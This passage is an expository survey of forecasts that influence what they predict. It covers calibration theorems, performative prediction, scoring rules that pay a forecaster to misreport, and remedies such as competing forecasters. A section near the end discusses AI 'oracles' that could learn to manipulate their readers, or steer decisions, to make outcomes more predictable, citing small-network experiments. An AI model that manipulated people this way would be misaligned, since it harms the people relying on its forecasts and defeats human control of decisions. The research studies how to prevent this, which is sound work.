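Under Dawid's rule, no formula can bring *K* below 0.5, because every forecast below 0.5 is too low by more than 0.5 and every other forecast is too high by at least 0.5. Keeping the forecast secret does not help either if the forecaster is deterministic, meaning that the past record fixes each forecast. An opponent who knows the method can calculate the forecast, as Scriven's agent does.

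Belot proves in *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* that every deterministic forecaster is miscalibrated on "typical" sequences of weather. "Typical" is a technical term from topology here and does not mean "probable". A Bayesian forecaster assigns probability zero to these same sequences, so the result does not show how often forecasters would be miscalibrated on real weather.

### A forecaster who draws lots

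In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who may randomise can become calibrated no matter what the opponent does. The forecaster picks each day's forecast at random, for instance 70% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3.

The opponent may know the forecaster's entire method, all past forecasts and outcomes, and the probability of each possible forecast today. But the opponent must decide whether it rains before learning which forecast was drawn. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, note that calibration becomes impossible again if the opponent sees the draw first.

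Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that some way of randomising forecasts keeps the calibration error small, on average, against every opponent. They fix the number of days and allow only forecasts that are multiples of 1/*k*. If the opponent had to announce a strategy in advance, including the odds of any random choices, the forecaster could calculate the probability of rain each day and forecast it, rounded to the nearest multiple, and the calibration error would be small. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, a player who randomises in a finite game where one side's gain is the other's loss can do equally well, on average, without knowing the other side's strategy in advance.

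This proves that a method exists, but it isn't a practical way to find one. With ten days and eleven allowed forecasts, the forecaster would have to choose a probability for each of 11¹⁰²³ deterministic methods. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) describes a much simpler approach, in which the forecaster chooses each day's forecast so that its error tends to offset past errors.

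Suppose it has rained on 6 of the 10 days with a forecast of 40%, and on 4 of the 10 days with a forecast of 50%. The first group has two rainy days too many and the second has one too few, so the sum of the squares of these imbalances is 4 + 1 = 5. The forecaster now announces 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. Rain would increase the first imbalance if the forecast is 40% and reduce the second if it is 50%, and a dry day would do the reverse. On average, the sum of squares becomes 5.42 if it rains and 5.35 if it doesn't, so the opponent's choice hardly matters. An opponent who saw the forecast before choosing the weather would make it rain after "40%" and keep it dry after "50%", which would raise the average to 6.75.

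If the allowed forecasts are close together, the sum grows slowly enough for the imbalances to shrink as a share of all days, apart from a small remainder due to the spacing. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) shows that this remainder is unavoidable. If the allowed forecasts are at least Δ apart, an opponent who knows the odds can keep bringing the average error back to Δ/4 or more, either for forecasts above 0.5 or for the rest. For forecasts in whole percentages, that is a quarter of a percentage point, which few users would notice.

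The number of days required is a bigger practical problem. Under Foster and Vohra's original bound, the total error over *T* days can grow in proportion to *T*²ᐟ³, so halving the average error can take eight times as many days. Dagan and colleagues recently proved that a smaller exponent is possible but did not give its value, and *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T²ᐟ³* (2026) gives explicit bounds.

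### When the opponent has read the forecast

When a forecast is public, the forecaster cannot hide a random draw from the opponent. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, therefore relax the standard of calibration. Ordinary calibration judges forecasts of 29.99% and 30.01% separately. Suppose it rains on 10 of 200 days with a forecast of 30.01%, and on 80 of 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Judged separately, both forecasts are badly wrong, but it rained on 90 of the 300 days combined, which is exactly 30%. Smooth calibration pools nearby forecasts, giving less weight to those further away.

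Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic forecaster can be smoothly calibrated against every opponent, including one who reads the forecast first. Against Dawid's rule, a forecaster can achieve this by forecasting 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. It then rains every second day, and every forecast is close to 50%. The forecaster who used Laplace's formula ends up in a similar position, because the forecasts of 33%, 40% and 43% gradually rise towards 50%. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) sets a limit on how quickly any forecaster can reduce smooth calibration error. Some of the ideas in its proof came from the AI model GPT-6 Astra.

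If people's reactions to forecasts follow a fixed, continuous function, a smoothly calibrated forecaster must announce approximate fixed points most of the time. Brouwer's theorem proves that a fixed point exists, and the forecaster's method finds approximate ones by using past outcomes.

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, in *Defensive Forecasting*, arrive at a similar result through betting. They add a sceptic, who bets at the forecaster's odds and grows rich if the forecasts are bad. Let *y* be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A stake of *s* on rain changes the sceptic's capital by *s*(*y* − *p*), and a negative stake is a bet against rain. Each day the sceptic first announces a rule *S*(*p*), which gives the stake for every possible forecast. The forecaster then proceeds as follows:

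1. If *S*(*p*) = 0 for some forecast *p*, announce that *p*, so that the sceptic bets nothing.
2. If *S* is always positive, announce 100%, since a bet on rain at those odds can't win anything.
3. If *S* is always negative, announce 0%, for the corresponding reason.

If *S* is continuous, it can't change sign without passing through zero, so one of the three cases always applies and the sceptic never gains. The strategy fails if the sceptic may use a rule with a jump. Vovk and Shafer describe a sceptic who bets on rain when the forecast is below 0.5 and against it otherwise. If the opponent follows Dawid's rule, this sceptic can double their capital every day.

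Only the sceptic's betting rule has to be continuous, so the opponent who controls the rain may still follow Dawid's rule. Vovk and colleagues show that the forecasts then approach 0.5, and that a continuous test can't distinguish those just below 0.5 from those just above it. The forecaster is still wrong every day, but only someone who reads the forecasts with unlimited precision could exploit the errors.

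In a 2006 talk, *Defensive forecasting and competitive on-line prediction*, Vovk calls continuity and randomisation two "very natural" cheats. In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), he derives the randomised method from the continuous one by smoothing out the jumps in the sceptic's strategy.

### Learning to predict people who react

An insurer that doesn't know how homeowners will react can't calculate a fixed point. Perdomo shows how a predictor can learn to make accurate public forecasts in such cases. Suppose a hospital predicts heart disease from facts *x* about a patient, such as age and smoking history. The forecast *p* affects the patient's treatment and habits, which in turn affect the chance of disease. That chance may depend on *x* and *p* in any way, including with jumps where doctors apply a cut-off.

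Let *y* be 1 if the patient develops the disease and 0 otherwise. Perdomo's criterion for accuracy uses a collection *C* of tests, each of which assigns a weight *c*(*x*, *p*) to every combination of patient and forecast. The forecasts pass if, for every test in the collection,

|E[*c*(*x*, *p*)(*y* − *p*)]| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over patients, after they have reacted, and ε is a small tolerance. A test that gives everyone a weight of 1 requires only that the average forecast match the overall rate of disease, which by Perdomo's account is the standard that the fixed-point papers of 1954 used. A test that gives weight only to smokers requires the same match among smokers, and a test that gives weight only to forecasts near 30% checks calibration there.

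For yes-or-no outcomes, this is equivalent to a criterion called outcome indistinguishability. Suppose a computer makes a second set of hospital records by replacing each real outcome with a random one, which is "disease" with probability *p*. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable if no test in a chosen collection can tell the real records from the simulated ones. In the words of *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024), which applies the idea to predicting links in social networks, "no analyst can refute the validity of the predictor" with those tests. An analyst who saw only the hospital's records might conclude that the forecasts had not influenced the patients.

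To meet the criterion, Perdomo uses K29, an algorithm that Vovk, Takemura and Shafer built from defensive forecasting. For each new patient, it does the following:

1. For any candidate forecast *p*, add up the past errors *y* − *p*, giving more weight to earlier cases in which the patient and the forecast were similar. Call the total *S*(*p*).
2. If *S*(1) is zero or positive, announce 100%. Otherwise, if *S*(0) is zero or negative, announce 0%.
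3. In all other cases, find a forecast where *S*(*p*) = 0 by repeatedly halving the range, and announce it.
4. Observe what happens to the patient and add the new error to the record.

After *n* patients, the hospital has *n* slightly different forecasting rules, one from each round. For every later patient, it picks one of these rules at random and announces that rule's forecast.

If the collection contains |*C*| tests with weights between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error on every test is at most

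√(|*C*|/*n*) + 4√((ln|*C*| + ln(1/δ))/*n*).

For ten tests and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.12 after 10,000 patients and 0.012 after a million. These are worst-case figures, so the real error may be much smaller. The hospital does not need to know the response function, and the function can have jumps. Nearly all earlier work on performative prediction assumed that it was smooth.

K29 requires the weights in its tests to vary continuously with the forecast, but patients' reactions need not. Dawid's rule shows that no deterministic algorithm could satisfy a test that sharply separates forecasts below 50% from the rest. The guarantee for later patients also assumes that they come from the same population and react as earlier patients did. If patients stop trusting the hospital, the stored rules can become inaccurate, and the hospital would have to keep learning. The method suits a hospital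 with thousands of patients far better than an insurer that publishes one figure each winter.

### Accurate forecasts that nobody should want

Perdomo also argues that forecasts can meet this criterion and still be poor. In the previous section's example, an event always turns out one percentage point more or less likely than forecast. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 50% and a very slightly higher figure satisfies every continuous test almost exactly, because the two errors cancel. Yet the average squared error is the largest that any forecasting rule could produce in this example, and far larger than if the forecaster always said 0%.

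Researchers call the coin-tossing forecaster performatively stable because no other rule would have better predicted the outcomes that followed its forecasts. But another rule would have led to different outcomes, which a hospital would never discover by comparing rules only on its existing records. Perdomo therefore wants forecasters to consider how their forecasts affect events, and calls a rule performatively optimal if it has the lowest error on the outcomes it produces itself.

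Optimal accuracy does not guarantee a good outcome either. In the same example, always saying 100% makes the event happen 99% of the time, so it is as accurate as always saying 0%. If the event is heart disease, a hospital that cared only about accuracy would be indifferent between almost everyone falling ill and almost everyone staying well. Perdomo notes that a forecaster can instead use a measure of success that rewards good outcomes directly.

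Vovk's 2006 talk gives a starker example. Each day a decision maker chooses 0 or 1, and the outcome always copies the choice. The loss is 1 if both are 0, 0 if both are 1, and 2 if they differ. The decision maker believes that the outcome will be 0 every day and so chooses 0, because choosing 1 would then give a larger loss. The forecast comes true every time, and the decision maker loses 1 every day without finding out that choosing 1 would have led to no loss.

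### Why calibration doesn't help with the next choice

Calibration is valuable when people act on forecasts. Foster and Hart's 2021 paper gives the example of a traveller in an unfamiliar city. If the local forecasts are calibrated, the traveller can follow a simple rule, such as carrying an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70%, without studying the forecaster's past record.

Calibration is a property of averages, so a forecaster can be calibrated without saying much about any particular day. Foster and Hart (2023) compare two forecasters in a place where it rains every other day. One forecasts 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry days, and the other always forecasts 50%. Both have a calibration error of zero, although the second one's forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

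Stricter tests don't fully solve this problem. Foster and Vohra's 2011 review describes a theorem of Alvaro Sandroni about tests that give a result after a fixed number of days. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is very likely to pass such a test, then a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also be very likely to pass it, by randomising their forecasts suitably. The theorem places no limit on the forecaster's computing power. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a test that is quick to run but that an ignorant forecaster can pass only by factoring large numbers, which computer scientists believe to be very hard. More computing power can therefore help a forecaster pass without knowing the true probabilities.

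None of this helps a predictor that must tell the box with two lights which colour it will flash. Naming a colour amounts to a forecast of 0% or 100%, and the box makes it wrong every time. A predictor that can hide its random draw can become calibrated over many rounds, but it will still name the right colour only half the time against an agent who tosses a fair coin.

Suppose the predictor may give probabilities, and the box reads them and flashes red only when the stated probability of red is below 50%. If the predictor said 50% every day, the box would flash green forever. The predictor has to alternate between 50.01% and 49.99%. The box then flashes red half the time, so the predictor is smoothly calibrated. Someone who takes these probabilities literally learns almost nothing about the next flash, but a bystander who knows how the box works can predict every colour from them, by betting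 on red whenever the stated probability of red is below 50%.

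## Models of incentives: what a forecaster paid for accuracy will say

The forecasters in the theorems so far only try to be right. Real forecasters usually want something else too, such as a fee or a reputation, and engineers train machine learning models to minimize some measure of error. A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the eventual outcome into a payment or a penalty. It is proper if forecasters get the best average score they can by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if any other statement gives them a worse one.

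The best-known example, the Brier score, comes from a 1950 article on weather forecasts. Let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who states the probability *p* receives a penalty of (*p* − *y*)². If the true probability is *q*, the average penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is the forecaster's error, which disappears when *p* = *q*. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, and is 0.25 for an event with a 50% chance and zero for a certainty. If an event has a 30% chance, a forecaster who says 30% receives an average penalty of 0.21, and one who says 10% or 50% receives 0.25.

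If the forecast has no effect on the event, the second term is fixed, and the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting honestly. A forecaster who can influence the event can reduce the second term as well. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) identify this as the source of the problem in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, since a forecaster can score better by making the event easier to predict, even if the forecast's error is larger.

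### A false report that pays

Suppose that publishing *p* makes an event happen with probability

*f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.7*p*.

For example, a forecast that a toy will sell out before Christmas can make that more likely, because parents hurry to the shops if they expect a shortage. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the probability it produces, is 66.7%. A forecaster who announces 66.7% is exactly right and receives an average penalty of 0.667 × 0.333, or 0.222.

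If the forecaster announces 100% instead, the toy sells out with probability 90%. The error adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the penalty and the remaining unpredictability adds 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, for a total of 0.1. Overstating the risk by ten points has more than halved the penalty for an accurate forecast. Even announcing 0%, which leaves a 20% chance of a shortage, gives a penalty of 0.2, lower than that for the accurate forecast.

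When the forecast has less influence on the outcome, the forecaster exaggerates less. If *f*(*p*) = 0.56 + 0.2*p*, the fixed point is 70%, but the best announcement is 76.7%, which gives the event a 71.3% chance. Announcing 76.7% instead of 70% lowers the penalty only from 0.21 to 0.207.

A little calculus shows why this is the normal case. When the forecaster raises *p* slightly, the average Brier penalty changes at the rate

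2(*p* − *f*(*p*)) + *f*′(*p*)(1 − 2*p*),

where *f*′(*p*) is the slope of the response function. At a fixed point the first term is zero. The second is zero only if the forecast is exactly 50% or if small changes in it have no effect. At any other fixed point between 0% and 100%, the forecaster gains by moving a little towards the nearer extreme if the event follows the forecast, and towards 50% if it moves the other way.

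*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, by Caspar Oesterheld and three colleagues, extends this to all smooth, strictly proper scoring rules and any number of outcomes. If the response function is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the probability that an honest forecast between the extremes also earns the highest expected score is zero. For any strictly proper rule and any fixed point between the extremes, some response function damps the forecast's influence and has no other fixed point, yet still gives a false report a higher expected score.

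### The bank run again

Their main example is a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast, and a run then happens with probability

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. The Brier penalties are easy to work out:

| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run after publication | Average penalty |
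|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

As with the earlier bank, accuracy gives an honest forecaster no reason to prefer a forecast of 10% to one of 90%. But the forecaster would be paid most for falsely reporting that a run is certain.

### How large the errors can be

With the Brier score and two outcomes, the error of the highest-paying report is at most the steepest slope of the response function multiplied by the report's distance from 50%. If each percentage point in the forecast changes the event's probability by at most a fifth of a point, that report will be off by at most ten points.

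For straight-line response functions with slopes between 0 and 1, the forecaster's error is largest at a slope of 0.5. At that slope, if the fixed point is just above 50%, the forecaster announces 100% and the event happens about 75% of the time. At steeper slopes the error shrinks because the event follows the forecast more closely. The toy forecaster, with a slope of 0.7, is wrong by only ten points but has raised the chance of a shortage from 66.7% to 90%. Judging the forecaster's influence by the size of its errors would therefore underestimate that influence where it is strongest.

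For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable scoring rule can bring the error as close to zero as anyone likes. The rules they use are exponential. One such rule pays the forecaster

*e*^(*Kp*) × (1/*K* + *y* − *p*),

where a larger *K* makes the rule stricter. Setting the slope of the expected payment to zero gives *p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*)/*K*, so the exaggeration is the slope divided by *K*. With *K* = 70, the toy forecaster announces 70%, and the toy sells out 69% of the time.

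The drawback is that the penalty for a small misstatement depends too heavily on the true probability. With *K* = 70, the penalty is about 117,000 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. No employer could pay a human expert on such terms, and engineers who trained a model this way would probably get one that was inaccurate for probabilities near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with the same guarantee has this defect, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

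The rule also gives the forecaster a reason to prefer one honest report over another. The version above pays more for higher forecasts, so it would favour the 90% forecast of a bank run. A version that paid more for lower forecasts would favour 10%, but to choose the right version, the newspaper would have to know in advance whether a high or a low forecast would lead to the better outcome.

Even this repair fails when there are three or more outcomes. Whatever proper scoring rule the employer picks, some response function of a given steepness leads to an error above a certain minimum. When the forecast only weakly influences the outcome, that minimum is proportional to the steepness.

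To estimate the typical size of errors, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response functions for events with five outcomes and found the report with the best Brier score for each. In the 948 cases where the computer finished in time, the average distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.10, which is the distance when, for example, one outcome's probability is about seven points too high and another's is seven points too low. In a quarter of cases, the distance was above 0.138. The position of the fixed point affected the errors more than the strength of the influence did. Substantial errors were common among these functions, but the functions were not based on data about real readers.

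### Forecasters who ignore their own influence

In the toy example, the forecaster announces 100% only after considering how the announcement will change the event. Many forecasters instead look at what happened after their last forecast and adjust the next one. Perdomo and three co-authors drew this distinction in 2020 by defining two separate goals, according to *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026).

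These are the stability and optimality from the previous section. A stable rule produces outcomes on which no other rule would have done better. An optimal rule has the lowest loss when each rule is scored on the outcomes it produces. For a single probability and a strictly proper score, a forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point, so the stable forecast in the toy example is 66.7%. The optimal forecast is 100%.

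The optimal forecast of 100% looks wrong in hindsight, because the toy then sells out only 90% of the time. A forecaster who learns only from the record will therefore say 90% next year, which lowers the chance to 83%. Further corrections bring the forecast towards 66.7%, just as trial and error led the insurer to its fixed point. Perdomo and co-authors proved that such retraining converges if outcomes respond weakly enough to the forecasting rule and the loss function is suitably curved. For the Brier score and a single probability, these conditions require the slope of *f* to be below 1 everywhere.

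The bank's response function is steeper than that around 60%, so this fixed point is unstable. A forecaster who starts below it ends up at 10%, and one who starts above it ends up at 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this kind of forecaster safer than one who maximises the score, because it reaches a fixed point by accident rather than in pursuit of a goal. Losing their savings by accident may be about as bad for depositors, but this kind of forecaster has no reason to look for ways to influence people. Similarly, the price in a prediction market settles near a fixed point if each trader has only a small share of the market.

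Kehrenberg and colleagues, by contrast, think that whoever deploys a model usually wants the optimal rule, because it has the lowest loss, and settles for a stable one because it is easier to find and check. This ranking makes sense if the deployer is the one harmed by errors and nobody minds how the event turns out. It makes little sense for the bank, because the forecast with the lowest loss is the one that causes the run.

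If voters react to election forecasts, a pollster could model their reactions and publish a more accurate figure, but Kehrenberg and colleagues advise against this in their survey. They want such forecasts to be simple enough for others to audit, and free of any attempt to manipulate voters. They also conclude that the field has defined its subject too broadly. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) find the same tension between predicting accurately and steering people towards an outcome, and warn that retraining can settle on a poor result. Both teams also criticise the evidence, because researchers have tested many of the proposed methods only on theoretical models or artificial data, and have few standard data sets on which to compare them.

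### Forecasts of the form "if you do A, then X"

If a bank's model predicts that a customer is likely to default, the bank charges more interest, which makes default even more likely. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention a simple solution, which is to have the model predict the risk of default at each interest rate. The prediction then influences which rate the bank chooses, but not what happens at that rate.

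Boeken and colleagues develop this idea with the example of an epidemic. Suppose a forecaster announces the probability that there will be many cases, and officials order social distancing if it is above 50%. Distancing always keeps cases low, and without it there are always many. Any forecast above 50% therefore leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many, so no unconditional forecast is correct. The forecaster could instead predict many cases without distancing and few with it. Officials who want few cases would then order distancing, and this conditional forecast would be correct, as it would be if they did nothing.

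This works because the forecast affects the epidemic only through the officials' decision. Boeken and colleagues express this condition in a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The decision must d-separate the forecast from the outcome, which means that no connection between them remains once the decision is fixed.

The condition can fail in two ways. First, an alarming forecast might frighten people into staying at home whatever the officials do, so the forecast would affect the number of cases directly. The forecaster would then have to make the forecast conditional on the public's behaviour as well. Second, officials might react both to the forecast and to hospital reports that the forecaster hasn't seen. If they order distancing after a mild forecast, they have probably seen something alarming in the reports. The chance of many cases, given distancing,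 would then differ between mild and alarming forecasts.

If we know only which arrows exist, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if this condition holds. In a particular case, a correct forecast may exist even when the condition fails, as the fixed-point theorems show for plain forecasts.

Conditional forecasts suit advice better than news. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change publishes temperature projections for several levels of greenhouse gas emissions, and governments can compare them before choosing a policy. But a depositor who reads that a bank will fail if 80% of customers withdraw their money still needs another way to forecast how many will.

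### Steering the decision

Conditional forecasts create a new opportunity to cheat, because nobody can check the forecast for an option that nobody took. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, traffic jams on Route A are hard to predict. A forecaster can falsely announce a terrible jam there, so that all drivers take the more predictable Route B. Only the forecast for Route B is then tested, and it is accurate.

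Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm analysed this problem in 2010. Suppose a company will launch whichever of two products has the better forecast. The first has a 50% chance of success and the second a 25% chance. If the forecaster reports both figures honestly, the company launches the first product, and the average Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that the first product has only a 20% chance, the company launches the second, whose outcome is easier to predict. The average penalty falls to 0.1875, but the company's chance of success is halved.

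Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats success and failure alike, can solve this with a single forecaster. If the company always takes the option that looks best, no such rule gives the forecaster a strict incentive to be honest about it.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast of the risk can be correct, because any forecast above 70% leads to a risk of 20% and any other forecast leads to a risk of 90%. The best-paid forecast is exactly 70%. At that forecast, the patients get no extra care and 90% of them die. The forecast is 20 points too low, but its average Brier penalty is only 0.13, compared with more than 0.4 for any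 forecast above 70%.

Asking for conditional forecasts doesn't remove the danger. If the forecaster honestly says 90% without extra care and 20% with it, the hospital gives the care and the penalty is 0.16. If the forecaster instead says 90% without extra care and 95% with it, the hospital withholds the care. Only the 90% forecast, which is exactly right, is then tested against outcomes, and the penalty falls to 0.09.

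Boeken and colleagues prove more generally that no ordinary scoring rule that distinguishes good forecasts from bad ones can make honesty the best strategy with every possible decision maker. Their result covers conditional forecasts that satisfy their causal condition, and it doesn't assume that the decision maker picks the best-looking option. For example, suppose one option can't fail and another fails half the time, but a suspicious manager picks the first only if the forecaster gives it at least a 10% chance of failure. If the forecaster honestly reports 0%, the manager picks the second option and the forecaster's penalty is 0.25. Reporting 10% leads the manager to pick the first option and reduces the penalty to 0.01, even though the false figure is about the option taken. Few managers behave like this one, so the theorem leaves room for solutions that assume something about how people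 decide or that use more information.

### Paying for results, or only for error

One solution is to give the forecaster a stake in the decision. If the company pays the forecaster a fixed share of its profit, they want it to launch the better product. But this doesn't reward accurate probabilities. If the company would launch the first product either way, the forecaster earns as much by giving it a 90% chance as by giving it the correct 50%.

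Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small bonus for accuracy. The company has to know that its options differ in value by more than some amount, and it keeps the bonus below that amount. If a success is worth 1, the two launches are worth 0.5 and 0.25 on average. With a bonus of 0.2 × (1 − the Brier penalty), an honest forecaster receives an average of 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65. A forecaster who steers the company to the second product receives about 0.41, and one who exaggerates the first product's chances to 90% receives about 0.62.

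To do this, the company must be able to state what each outcome is worth. That is easy when the outcome is profit, but much harder for a hospital or a government. Hudson adds that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or is able to report.

The other solution of Boeken and colleagues is to charge the forecaster only for error. The Brier penalty is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), and the trouble comes from the second term, so the employer subtracts an estimate of it. Suppose the same forecast applies to *n* similar and independent cases, and the event happens in a share *r* of them. The employer charges

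(*r* − *p*)² − *r*(1 − *r*)/(*n* − 1),

which on average equals (*p* − *q*)² exactly. If the toy forecaster announces 100% and the toy sells out in 90 of 100 similar towns, the charge is about 0.009. An announcement of 66.7% would bring an average charge of zero, so the false report no longer pays.

This method doesn't require knowing what the outcomes are worth, and two cases are enough to set the incentive correctly on average. But there may be only one case, such as a single bank or epidemic. The method also leaves the forecaster indifferent between outcomes when we would want it to prefer one. The forecaster faces no penalty for forecasting either a 10% or a 90% chance of a bank run, or for steering the company to the second product, provided the forecast for that product is right.

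In an older remedy, from a 2011 paper by Yiling Chen and colleagues, the decision maker occasionally chooses at random. Suppose the company launches the worse-looking product 1% of the time and multiplies the forecaster's penalty by 100 when it does. The average penalty for an error is then the same for either product, so the forecaster gains nothing by influencing the choice. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a very bad option, however rarely. A hospital, for example, could hardly withhold treatment from one patient in a hundred to encourage honest forecasts.

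### Setting forecasters against each other

Hudson's own answer is to hire at least two forecasters and pay each for doing better than the rest. With two, each one's score is its own Brier penalty subtracted from the other's. If the forecasts are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first forecaster's average score is

(*p*₂ − *q*)² − (*p*₁ − *q*)².

The term *q*(1 − *q*) cancels. Making the outcome more predictable helps both forecasters equally, so neither has any reason to do it. The rival's forecast replaces the estimate used in the previous method, so the employer doesn't need a batch of similar cases.

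When the forecasters disagree, the employer in Hudson's main version takes the more favourable forecast for each option and then picks the best option. Suppose both forecasters tell the company that the first product has a 20% chance of success. If one of them switches to the true figure of 50%, the company launches that product, and the honest forecaster gains 0.3² = 0.09 at the other's expense. If one of them instead claims that the second product has a 60% chance, the company launches it, and that forecaster loses 0.35², or about 0.12, to an honest rival. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the company takes the option it would have chosen if it had known the true probabilities. He also proves that, among symmetric rules, only zero-sum rules of this kind can achieve this, so a company is unlikely to hit on such incentives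 by accident.

Trusting the more favourable forecast could be dangerous outside equilibrium. If one forecaster mistakenly told the hospital that patients without extra care had a 10% risk of death, the hospital would withhold the care, and penalising the forecaster's score afterwards would not help the patients. With two forecasters, the employer can average their forecasts instead, and the theorem still holds for decision makers with ordinary consistent preferences.

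The options also need to be specific enough. If the employer asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecaster could still influence which dish they order. Listing every dish at every restaurant creates many options, but the employer can split the list in half, ask which half to choose from, and repeat. This takes ten comparisons for 1,024 options.

Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately rewarded models for influencing which action a simulated user took. Models without a rival became accurate about the chosen action, but their forecasts for the other actions got worse and the user's results soon stopped improving. Models trained against a copy or variant of themselves became more accurate about all the actions, and their users did better. Competition between two slightly different predictions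 also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and it worked faster than training in which forecasts had no influence.

The experiment shows that the method can work with learning systems, not only ideal reasoners, but the setting was far simpler than a hospital. The proofs also assume that all forecasters know the true probabilities. A zero-sum score removes only the motive that comes from the score, so a forecaster who owned shares in a rival company would still have a reason to recommend the worse product.

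### Machines that only answer questions

Much of this work grew out of a proposal to make very capable AI systems safer by having them only answer questions. Such a system, called an oracle, would make forecasts but pursue no goals of its own, and people would decide what to do with its answers. If its makers reward it for accuracy, though, it may give answers that make the world more predictable. Hudson repeats an extreme version of this worry, that "a dead human is more predictable than a live one."

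An oracle need not have this motive. A model trained to predict old records can't change them, so its training doesn't reward influence. Hudson lists several ways the motive might still arise. A model might search for the answer with the best expected score, as the toy forecaster does. Developers or markets might repeatedly keep the models with the best records, and some of those models might have done well by influencing outcomes. A model might also carry habits from historical data into a setting where its answers have effects. These mechanisms are possible, but the experiment with small networks shows only that a model will learn to steer outcomes when its training directly rewards it.

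Abram Demski dramatised the question in a 2019 short story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic". A company builds a machine to minimise its prediction errors, and the people around it argue about whether it will learn to manipulate them with self-fulfilling prophecies. The story lays out the arguments but is not evidence for any of them.

Hudson traces the concern about oracles to a 2017 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, which also proposed a remedy of scoring only the answers that nobody reads. After the machine produces an answer, a random device occasionally hides it from everyone until the outcome is known, and the machine's makers then score it against that outcome. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the machine gets no score. A machine that only maximizes its score then has no incentive to influence its readers, because the answers they read don't count toward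 it.

The drawback is that the machine forecasts what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Suppose hiding the toy forecast has the same effect as announcing 0%, so that the toy then sells out with probability 20%. The machine will honestly answer "20%", but when parents read that forecast, the chance rises to 34%. The method is therefore most useful for questions about what would happen without the forecast, such as whether a bridge will collapse if nobody repairs it.

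## Laboratory experiments: people who know they are being predicted

People who know that someone is predicting them can try to prove the predictor wrong. The theorems assume that they succeed whenever they see the forecast in time, and that they can otherwise make themselves unpredictable by tossing a coin. In experiments, people are fairly good at defying a forecast they can see, but bad at acting unpredictably when they can't see it.

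### Machines that play matching pennies

In the 1950s, David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories each built a machine that played the matching game against their colleagues. Each machine guessed whether the player would choose heads or tails and kept its guess hidden until the player had chosen, so a player who chose by tossing a coin would have broken even on average.

According to Bailey, who wrote an online version of the game, Shannon thought people were a poor source of random behaviour and built his machines to demonstrate it. *On Hagelbarger's and Shannon's matching pennies playing machines* (Breazu, Volovici and colleagues, 2020) explains how the two designs worked. Shannon's machine distinguishes eight situations by whether the player won the round before last, whether they then repeated or switched their choice, and whether they won again. For each situation, it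 records whether the player repeated or switched on the last two occasions. If the player did the same thing both times, the machine predicts they will do it again. Otherwise it guesses at random. If a player tends to switch after losing twice with the same choice, for example, the machine will soon predict the switch.

Hagelbarger's machine needed about twice as many relays. It kept a running count of what it should have played in each situation. If it had lost the last two times in a situation, it played at random instead of using the count, which limited its losses to a player who had worked out its pattern.

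The machines usually won against people. A more recent AI program, which models how its opponent reasons, beat 27 of 30 volunteers. But a predictor can win most matches without guessing very well. One that is right 55% of the time will finish ahead in about 82% of 100-round matches. Beating many people therefore shows that people have habits, but not that any particular choice is easy to predict.

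A player who knew the design of Shannon's machine could beat it much more often than by flipping a coin. In each of the eight situations, they would repeat their choice twice, switch twice, and then start the pattern again. After two identical responses, the machine predicts a third and is wrong. After two different ones, it guesses and is right half the time, so it would win only a quarter of the rounds overall. Like Scriven's agent, the player copies the predictor's calculation and acts against the result. This doesn't take great intelligence, but few people could remember sixteen past responses while playing.

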